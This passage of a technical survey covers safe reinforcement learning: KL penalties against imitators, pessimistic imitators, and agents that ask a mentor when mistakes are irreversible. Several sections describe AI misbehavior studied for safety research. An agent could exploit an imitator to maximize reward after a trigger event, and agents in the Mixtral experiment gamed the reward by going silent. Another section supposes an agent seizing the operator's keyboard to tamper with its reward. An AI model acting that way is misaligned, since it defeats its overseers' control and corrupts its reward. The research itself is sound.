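Computing the KL penalty requires the behavior policy's probabilities, which are unknown when a person produced the data. Engineers therefore train an imitator on the data and penalize the policy for departing from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that a policy can stay close to the imitator and still do things the person would never do.

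The gap comes from what an imitator has not seen. Suppose the doctors have a third action they would never take. An imitator that has watched 200 visits cannot be sure of this, and a simple rule that adds one imaginary example of each of the three actions gives the third a probability of 1/203. A learner that always takes the third action has an infinite divergence from the doctors but a divergence of only 5.3 from the imitator. With 20,000 visits, its divergence from the imitator rises to 9.9. In a state the imitator has never seen, each action gets a probability of 1/3, and the divergence is only 1.1.

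Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a certain date, every hypothesis about the person has a counterpart that agrees with it until the event and then predicts that the person will do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Data from before the event fit both equally well, so the imitator must still give the counterpart some probability, which depends on how much longer its program is. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize its reward for a one-time penalty, however long it continues. More training data help very little, because the agent then only has to wait for a slightly more complicated event.

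Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model, which served as both the imitator and a simulated student. An agent played the teacher and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing, and the student often gave an empty reply, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. A separate model judged Mixtral's own conversations better than those of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and better than those of the 10-nat agents in 85%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence.

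The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little KL divergence, steer an imitator into simple behavior that people do not show. It does not test whether this leads to disaster, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. They do not recommend replacing KL with another measure of closeness, and they prove that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, works worse. Under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the imitator is perfect.

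The objection does not apply directly to a penalty based on visit counts, which gives an untried action the lowest possible value instead of a small probability that the learner can exploit. But with many states, a learner has to generalize using features or a neural network, and an action that nobody took can then receive only a small penalty.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that is still plausible. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10, the imitator gives them 0.90 and 0.05. With the remaining probability of 0.05, it asks the person for help. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would,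 so a policy that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person.

The requests become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum even over an unlimited future. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a collection of separately trained models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the collection might leave out the hypothesis that matters.

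## Why ask a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone?

Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator asks a person for help when its hypotheses about that person disagree. A learner has a more basic reason to ask when some mistakes are permanent, because neither optimism nor pessimism can then guarantee a good result.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the danger of irreversible mistakes with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

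Suppose the learner receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and spends the first of $T$ steps choosing between two actions, one leading to each. If it takes action 1 with probability $p$, its expected regret is $(1-p)(T-1)$ when action 1 leads to Heaven and $p(T-1)$ when action 1 leads to Hell. It has no data, so $p$ must be the same in both cases, and the larger of the two regrets is at least $(T-1)/2$, or about 500 when $T = 1{,}000$. The learner finds out where action 1 leads after one step, but by then it cannot change its choice.

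Optimism and pessimism both choose at random here, because the bonuses or penalties on the two untried actions are equal. They behave differently if the learner instead has one familiar action, say with a reward of 0.5 a step, and one untried action that leads to either Heaven or Hell. The optimist takes the untried action and loses 0.5 a step forever if it leads to Hell, while the pessimist never takes it and misses out on an extra 0.5 a step forever if it leads to Heaven. In a bandit, the optimist would go back to the familiar arm after a few bad pulls.

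Hell is a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret on broad classes of problems eventually enter every trap they come across, because they keep exploring. For example, a learner that picks one of four actions at random in 1% of its steps takes each action by chance about once in 400 steps. If one of those actions leads into a trap, the learner has about a 92% chance of falling in within 1,000 steps.

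### Ways out that need no mentor

Regret guarantees usually assume, as those for UCBVI and UCRL2 do, that the learner can recover from every error. A less obvious version of this assumption redefines regret to compare the learner with a reference policy only on the states the learner reaches. Under this definition, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues include the reward guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent, which also defers to a mentor, among guarantees of this kind.

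Another approach is to give the learner some knowledge of what is safe. In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner has to keep its expected cost per episode within a budget. If it knows the constraint exactly, it can rule out unsafe actions from the start. If it has to estimate the costs, it can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety by adding a bonus to its reward estimates and a margin to its cost estimates. It then follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

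Suppose the budget is 0.10 per episode, the learner knows a safe policy with a cost of 0.04, and an untried policy might have a cost as high as 1. The learner can use the untried policy in one episode out of 16, because $\tfrac{15}{16}\times0.04+\tfrac{1}{16}\times1=0.10$. Once it has enough data to conclude that the untried policy's cost is at most 0.20, it can use that policy in three episodes out of eight. If the safe policy's cost were the full 0.10, the learner could never try the other one.

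This is why such methods need a known policy that is safe by a margin. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* discusses two algorithms, by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024), that satisfy constraints the learner does not know in advance. Both assume that the learner has such a policy, observes its costs and is periodically reset. A limit on average cost makes sense for a warehouse robot that somebody can repair, but it does little for a learner that cannot recover from its first crash.

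### Why a small average loss is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the usual reward with a probability. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the chance that the learner avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps is then the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. A payoff of 0.999 at every step looks nearly perfect, and the average loss is only 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, however, the chance of survival is about 37%, and over 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000. The total loss therefore has to approach zero as the task gets longer, whereas in ordinary online learning only the loss per step has to.

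The total can shrink as the number of steps grows because the learner knows $T$ in advance and adjusts its caution accordingly. A learner that expects a million steps asks more questions, and takes smaller risks on each step, than one that expects a thousand.

The learner never sees its payoffs, because in practice one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the payoffs cannot influence what it does, and the same guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions.

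Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general, if the learner's rate of queries falls towards zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe can approach 1, even when the mentor is always safe. In their proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two actions. They divide this range into many equal sections, and in each section one action is safe and the other slightly risky. The safe action can differ from one section to the next, so a query in one section gives no information about the others.

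For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never get a query, and in those the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. In the proof, the risk of a wrong action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so with $L=1$ and sections this narrow, the average mistake adds a risk of only 1 in 400,000. The learner still has only about a 32% chance of surviving. With a billion steps, a million queries and ten million sections, that chance falls to about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor survives for certain.

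The mentor's policy in this construction follows no pattern that the learner could extrapolate, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell rule out such policies by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension. With two actions, this is the size of the largest set of situations to which policies in the class can assign actions in every possible way. The class "treat the patient if the reading is above some threshold" has VC dimension 1, because no threshold policy treats a patient with a low reading and leaves one with a higher reading untreated. They also assume that the situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no set of situations is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed distribution such as the uniform one. If an adversary picks the situations exactly, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the threshold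 policies fail.

### Asking when no similar precedent exists

Knowing the class of policies limits how often the learner is wrong. To limit how much each mistake costs, both papers use an assumption called local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for all situations $s$ and $s'$

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Using in situation $s$ the action that the mentor chose in a similar situation $s'$ is almost as safe as using the mentor's action for $s$ itself. The maximum difference in risk is proportional to the distance between the two situations. If $L=0.1$ and two patients are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's treatment from one to the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

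Plaut and colleagues build their 2025 algorithm around this inequality. It keeps a list of precedents, which are the unfamiliar situations in which it asked, together with the mentor's answers. At each step it does the following:

1. A default learner proposes an action. In their concrete version, the default learner holds a weight for each of many candidate policies and lowers the weight of a policy whenever the mentor contradicts it.
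2. The algorithm finds the nearest precedent in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If that precedent is farther away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the algorithm asks, does what the mentor shows, and adds the situation to the list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks with a small probability $k/T$ at every step, whether or not the situation is familiar, and uses those answers to train the default learner.

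The second operation compares the current situation only with precedents for the proposed action. Suppose a patient's reading is 5.0 and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. In the algorithm's two precedents, the mentor treated a patient at 5.1 and waited with one at 6.5. If the default learner proposes treatment, the algorithm goes ahead, because the precedent for treatment is 0.1 away. If it proposes waiting, the algorithm asks the mentor despite having seen a very similar patient, because the only precedent for waiting is 1.5 away. So the algorithm takes a wrong action only if the mentor chose that same action in some situation within $\varepsilon$, and by local generalization the mistake lowers the payoff by at most $L\varepsilon$.

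### From a million steps to 32,000 questions

The total damage is at most the number of mistakes times $L\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes mistakes cheaper but requires more precedents, since the list has to cover the space of situations at intervals of about $\varepsilon$. In $n$ dimensions the number of precedents grows as $1/\varepsilon^{n}$. Plaut and colleagues balance these effects with $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and about $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ random questions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the number of queries and the regret in an MDP are then at most of order

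$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The following table gives the threshold and the share of steps on which the learner asks, again without constants:

| Dimensions $n$ | Threshold, million steps | Share of steps with a query, million steps | Share, billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 39% |

The share falls towards zero, as the definition of self-sufficiency requires, but in ten dimensions it would reach 3% only after about $10^{33}$ steps. The regret bound has the same exponent, so in ten dimensions the learner could lose half of the available reward over a million steps without exceeding the bound. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large.

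This rate is slow because the learner has to visit a high-dimensional space point by point, not because mistakes are permanent. Ortner and Ryabko proved a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable. The first version of the algorithm, in 2024, had a query bound of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, which is 10% of a million steps in one dimension and 72% in ten. The 2025 version queries the mentor less but has a slightly weaker bound on the damage.

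### Three reductions from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper covered only safety and ended with the question of whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and a single attempt. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered yes, using three steps that each convert the problem into an easier one. Each step is a theorem that applies to any algorithm of the right kind.

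The first takes an algorithm that is told the correct action after every step and adapts it to a learner that has to ask the mentor. The learner asks at random steps and trains only on those. Suppose it asks on 31,600 steps out of a million, or one in 31.6, and makes ten mistakes on them. Since these steps are a random sample, it should make about $10\times31.6=316$ mistakes overall. The number of mistakes on queried steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, because the class of policies the learner considers includes the mentor's own policy, which predicts the mentor perfectly.

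The second conversion adds the list of precedents. In one dimension with $L=1$, each of the 316 mistakes does at most 0.001 damage, so the total is at most about 0.32.

The third conversion leaves the algorithm unchanged and applies the result to MDPs. Plaut and colleagues split the learner's regret against the mentor into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states it visits, and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor. To bound the second part, they use the fact that the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function at once, and choose payoffs that describe the probability of moving into any given set of states. The guarantee then implies that the learner's states are distributed almost like the mentor's. A deviation can reduce the reward by at most 1 on each remaining step, so the regret is at most about $T$ times the total damage.

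In the example, that is 316,000 out of a possible million, ten times the figure without logarithms. The bound is thus weak at a million steps, even in one dimension. It matters because it is, Plaut and colleagues believe, the first proof that a learner in an infinite MDP with traps and no resets can approach a mentor's reward while asking for help less and less often.

### Two earlier kinds of help

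In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for environments with traps, assuming a finite number of states and actions and a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions and how an advisor behaves. The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling that draws a new hypothesis at regular intervals. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the algorithm delegates the step, and the advisor acts while the algorithm watches.

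For this to work, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state he must take one of the best actions with at least some small probability. His other choices can be mediocre. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, even an advisor who chooses at random can qualify. A learner that always delegated to him would do badly, but Kosoy's learner still approaches the best possible reward. Plaut and colleagues' learner is guaranteed only to match its mentor, so if it follows the mentor into Hell, it has no regret by that standard.

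Delegation is rare because each request yields information. The algorithm delegates only when at least a share $\eta$ of its belief lies on hypotheses that exclude the action in question. Whatever the advisor then does makes some hypotheses less likely. Kosoy shows that the expected information from each request is at least of order $\eta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the minimum probability that the advisor takes a best action. A learner that starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses has only $\ln N$ nats of information to gain, so it makes at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$ requests.

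In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner names a policy, and the helper shows what happens when that policy is followed from the current state. This requires no judgment from the helper, so a good simulator could do it. The regret is of order $\sqrt T$ for a large class of MDPs with traps, and the learner needs to see only about $\log T$ simulated steps. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-max and UCRL, optimistic methods that assume errors are recoverable.

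| | States | Help | Regret, million steps | Requests, million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | finite | shows the result of a policy that the learner names | about 1,000 | about 14 |
| Kosoy | finite | takes one action, never a trap | about 32,000 | about 32 |
| Plaut and colleagues, one dimension | infinite | shows the mentor's action | about 32,000 | about 32,000 |

These figures leave out large constants. Kosoy's regret bound for the worst hypothesis also grows as $N^{3/2}$, which is a factor of 32 for ten hypotheses and 1,000 for a hundred. (She measures time by a discounted horizon, so a million steps here means that rewards about a million steps away still matter.) Maillard and colleagues' bound contains a quantity that measures how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, this quantity can make both the regret and the number of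 simulated steps grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case.

A finite number of states also makes the task much easier, because a learner with enough time can ask about each one. In a hospital no two patients are exactly alike, so a learner needs a way to decide which earlier patients are relevant. This is mostly why Plaut and colleagues' learner makes so many requests.

### Can a learner tell that it is somewhere new?

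The guarantee depends most on the learner's ability to compute the distance to the nearest relevant precedent without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They do not require the learner to know $L$ or to have an explicit description of the space. The problem also cannot be solved without some assumption like local generalization. If every departure from the mentor were fatal, the learner would have to make no mistakes at all, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove impossible even for easy policy classes.

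Whether the assumption holds depends on how the learner represents situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry similar risks. But if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would place two very different cases close together, and the learner would copy a decision from one to the other instead of asking. A suitable representation would place them far apart.

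In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found this kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the learner learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the learner ran past it. The researchers used a second agent, trained on the test version, as the mentor. Over 1,000 generated levels, they compared signals for when the learner should ask the mentor for help.

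Five signals measured how unsure the learner was of its next action. Using any of them to decide when to ask for help beat playing without help, even when the learner asked rarely. But the learner rarely asked when it came upon the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked after it had already made the mistake of going to the right-hand wall, where it found no coin. An anomaly detector that compared the learner's internal representation of the screen with those from training did better than the five signals, but no better than asking at random moments. Random asking also clearly beat the five signals, probably because it brought in help earlier in the level.

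To see how much better a rule for asking could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the test levels, which a real learner could not do. Both far outperformed every other method. One received the screen as input and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the learner's internal representation and asked less when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the learner's representation did not include the coin, since the learner could earn full reward in training by running right.

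This is a serious problem for any method that measures distance inside a trained network. A level with the coin in the middle would look familiar, and the learner would follow its precedents past the coin. The result comes from one game and one training algorithm, so it does not show how common the problem is.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding when a learner should hand over to an expert. The tests covered 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The learner had mastered its training tasks alone and met both the expert and the unfamiliar tasks only at test time. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of a decision rule trained on the test tasks.

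Danesh and colleagues also found a way to choose among rules for when to ask the expert before deploying the learner. They trained a weaker copy of the learner on only a few of the training tasks, then tested it on the rest with the real learner as its expert. A rule that worked well for this pair was a reasonable choice for the real learner and its expert. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the learner will do on the new tasks. They attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the rules they tried rather than to this way of choosing among them.

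If somebody can rescue a stuck learner, it can learn directly which states are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* describes a learner for simulated robots that tries to detect and avoid such states, and calls for a person when it enters one. To train the detector, a person labels recorded states as recoverable or not. Once a robot is stuck it stays stuck, so the person can find when this happened by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half in which the robot got stuck, and so on. A recording of 1,000 steps needs about ten labels instead of 1,000. The learner needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. It still falls into traps while it learns, so the method suits a robot that has tipped over in a laboratory better than one operating on a patient.

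Plaut and colleagues' learner avoids such falls by relying entirely on its mentor. It must be able to reach her at any step, and her policy must never change. It also learns nothing from its own near misses, whereas a person who survives food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Plaut and colleagues list learning from such experiences as future work, along with starting from a recorded dataset, which could replace many of the early questions.

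## How can a pessimistic agent decide when to defer?

Plaut and colleagues' learner asks for help when a situation is too far from its precedents, so it needs a reliable measure of distance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that needs no such measure because it asks when the mentor might earn more than the agent can count on earning by itself. The agent is a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power, but it shows how the same pessimism can determine both what a learner does and when it asks.

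### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent keeps a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of every possible observation and reward after any history and action. Since these probabilities can depend on the whole history, the agent does not have to see the same state twice. The agent starts with some belief in each model and updates it by Bayes' rule, so a model gains weight when it gave what happened a higher probability than the other models did.

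At each step the agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal M^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting less and the value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves the pessimistic value.

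Suppose a hospital's agent can give a usual treatment or a new one, and has four world-models that disagree only about the new one:

| World-model | Weight | Value of the usual treatment | Value of the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With $\beta=0.95$ the agent keeps models A, B and C. The new treatment's worst case is 0.10, so the agent gives the usual one, for a pessimistic value of 0.50. With $\beta=0.80$ it keeps only A and B, and gives the new treatment because its worst case is 0.70. An agent that maximized its average over all four models would also choose the new treatment, which averages about 0.67.

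Cohen and Hutter took the idea from an optimistic agent that does the reverse. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012), the agent picks the policy and environment that together have the highest predicted value, here the new treatment and model A. It drops an environment once the evidence contradicts it, then picks again. If the chosen environment is never contradicted, the agent must be receiving the predicted rewards. These are at least as high as the best policy could earn in the true environment, because the true environment is still on the list.

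In deterministic environments, the optimist makes a bounded number of mistakes. With ten candidate environments and rewards that lose 10% of their weight per step, its value is within 1% of the maximum possible on all but about 460 steps. But that maximum is measured from the agent's current situation, so the optimist can still meet the bound after the new treatment has done permanent harm.

### When the agent hands over

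Besides its world-models, the agent keeps mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions. At each step it decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights.
2. It computes $X$, the value that this mentor would earn in this world.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
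4. It defers if $X>Y+Z$, where $Y$ is its own pessimistic value. It also defers whenever $Y=0$.

Suppose the hospital's agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to be one who always gives the new treatment or one who always gives the usual one. If it draws the first mentor-model and world-model A, then $X=0.8$ and $Y=0.5$. The agent defers if $Z$ is below the difference, 0.3, which happens with probability 0.3/2, or 15%. With world-model B the probability is 10%. With C or D, or with a mentor who gives the usual treatment, $X$ is no higher than $Y$ and the agent does not defer. Overall it defers with probability $\tfrac12(0.60\times0.15+0.25\times0.10)$, or about once in 17 visits.

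The noise makes the agent ask more often when the mentor's possible advantage is larger, and leaves some chance of asking even when that advantage is tiny. The random draws resemble Thompson sampling, except that the agent uses them only to decide whether to ask, not to choose its own actions.

### Why the mentor has to explore

The four models make the same predictions about the usual treatment, so giving only that treatment never changes their weights. Like the LCB learner that never tries option C, the agent would avoid the new treatment forever, even if A is true.

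The mentor can supply the missing evidence. Suppose the values in the table are also the chances of a good result on each visit, and the agent defers once. The mentor gives the new treatment and the patient recovers. The weights of A, B, C and D become about 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 and 0. A and B now hold more than 95% of the weight, so the new treatment's worst case rises to 0.70 and the agent starts giving it without help. The agent will never give the new treatment if the mentor never does.

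### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. Under this assumption, they prove that with probability 1 the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least that of the mentor's, to within any margin, however small. They also prove that the agent's probability of deferring approaches zero.

The proof of the first is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy stayed clearly better, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability. It would then see enough of the mentor's behavior that all its leading world-models would predict the results correctly. The worst-case value of copying the mentor would equal the true value, so the agent would copy her or do something better, which contradicts the assumption. Once the agent does at least as well as the mentor, a random draw rarely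 gives her a clear advantage, so the deferrals die out. The rule about $Y=0$ does not prevent this, because the proof also assumes that true rewards always exceed some small positive number, which rules out a worst case of zero in the long run.

Neither result includes a convergence rate. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, so under the theorem the agent could keep asking the mentor for a very long time. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, however bad, so protection against ruin depends on the third result.

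### Respecting precedent

The third theorem is about events that have never happened. For a given event $E$, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it in advance. The proof constructs a pessimistic twin of the true world:

1. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever.
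2. Until $E$ happens, the two models predict everything equally well, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E$, stays constant.
3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always keeps $\mu_E$ among its leading models. The worst case of any action that causes $E$ is then zero.
4. If some other action has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, then $Y=0$ and the agent defers.

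The remaining danger is that a run of misleading observations reduces the weight of the true model so much that its twin drops off the list. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$, which gives

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model. Suppose that belief is 0.01 and the twin starts with a thousandth of the true model's weight. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent has to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its belief. If the mentor acts alone for a while first, and this raises the belief in the true model to 0.5, then 99.9995% is enough.

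The required $\beta$ depends on the event. An event that takes a longer program to describe would normally have a twin with less weight, so for any fixed $\beta$ some events are too complicated for the guarantee to cover. The theorem also protects only against disasters that the mentor would not cause, since she is free to do new things. It applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is as reluctant to produce an unprecedented cure as an unprecedented injury, unless the mentor does so first.

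Deferring in this way is different from imitating. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent does not become indistinguishable from the mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, a possibility they had wondered about. For every $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, because both choices have precedents and heads clearly gives more reward.

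Cohen and Hutter also suggest, less formally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its own rewards. Suppose an operator types in the reward, and the agent cannot tell whether it is rewarded for satisfying the operator or for whatever number is entered. An ordinary Bayesian agent might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent considering both possibilities would expect little reward from doing so, because it would assume that reward depends on satisfying the operator, who would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is no substitute for a proof.

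### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that even a careful agent cannot explore safely on its own if it must also learn the best policy in every possible environment. They examine agents that are asymptotically optimal, a standard that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined in two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. In the strong version, the agent's value approaches the best value available from its current position, in every computable environment. In the weak version, its average shortfall approaches zero.

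Even an agent in a trap can satisfy this condition, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that a strongly optimal agent eventually causes every event that it remains able to cause. It therefore either destroys itself or reaches a state where it no longer can. They count the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself. Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents.

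In the proof, an agent tries some course of action 50 times and then gives it up for good. The agent cannot rule out a computable world that is identical to the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. Giving up would be a permanent mistake in that world, so an agent that is optimal in every computable world has to try again, however many times it has already tried. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will. A pessimistic agent instead imagines a world in which the unfamiliar action stops all reward.

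The theorem has to assume that no course of action in the true world gives nearly maximal reward forever. Otherwise, the agent might find such a course of action and reasonably stop exploring. But three known asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

An ordinary Bayesian agent may stop exploring even without added pessimism. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to at least 0.59. After a failure at step 100, trying it again is worth at most about 0.46, less than the safe action, so the agent gives up and might miss a reward of 1. However, the agent considers only expected reward, so it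 may still explore dangerously early on, when it knows least.

### Mentee, an agent that asks for information

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. When it acts for itself, it maximizes its average reward over all its models rather than its reward in the worst case. Its probability of deferring depends on how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor by watching her for one step, two steps and so on. Since it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of deferring approaches zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

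Mentee may defer to learn something that has no effect on reward, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent defers only if the mentor might earn more or if its own worst case is zero. The two agents also act differently when they don't defer. In the hospital example, Mentee would give the new treatment on any visit when it did not defer, because the treatment has the higher average, even though model D gives a 3% chance of disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge this problem and claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, since Mentee can still generalize badly and enter a trap while trying to earn reward.

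Mentee was tested in simulated grids of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, while others were traps where the agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

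The test favored Mentee, which knew in advance that each cell was empty, a wall, a reward or a trap, and whose list of possible mentors suited the one it had. But it could plan only six steps ahead, using random simulations instead of an exact calculation. The results show that deferring can work when the agent's models fit the world, and that an agent can learn to beat a weak mentor. The experiment did not test the pessimistic agent's rule or its theorem about precedent.

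### From the ideal agent to a working one

Cohen and Hutter include an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it can run only with very simple sets of models. To plan, it examines every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a certain length. With four actions, ten possible combinations of observation and reward, a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, the sequences have 459 steps, and there are more than $10^{735}$ of them. The 2020 paper contains no experiments and leaves comparing the agent with a human mentor to later work.

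The assumption that the true world is on the list conflicts with the need for a list short enough to compute with. A list of all computable worlds would almost certainly include the true one, but nobody can calculate with it. If a shorter list omits the true world, the proof no longer applies, because it relies on the weight of the true model and its twin. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun learner shows how a practical agent could fail in this way. Its internal representation seems to have left out the coin. If all of an agent's world-models had the same gap, they would agree in the situation where the agent ought to ask the expert.

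The theorems also guarantee only that the agent will eventually do about as well as its mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is poor. Cohen and Hutter expect that a 99% pessimistic agent would often beat a human, because people overlook many patterns that their own observations make at least 99% certain. This is a conjecture about people and doesn't follow from the theorems. The agent's rule for asking also ignores the value of the mentor's time, so it defers as readily to a surgeon in the middle of an operation as to one who is free.

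## When is asking worth its cost?

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, a learner that loses reward by asking must compare that loss with the reward it expects to gain from the answer. Decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information and worked out how to calculate it in the 1960s.

### The price of one answer

Suppose a question costs $c$ and the learner expects answer $y$ with probability $P(y)$. The value of information is

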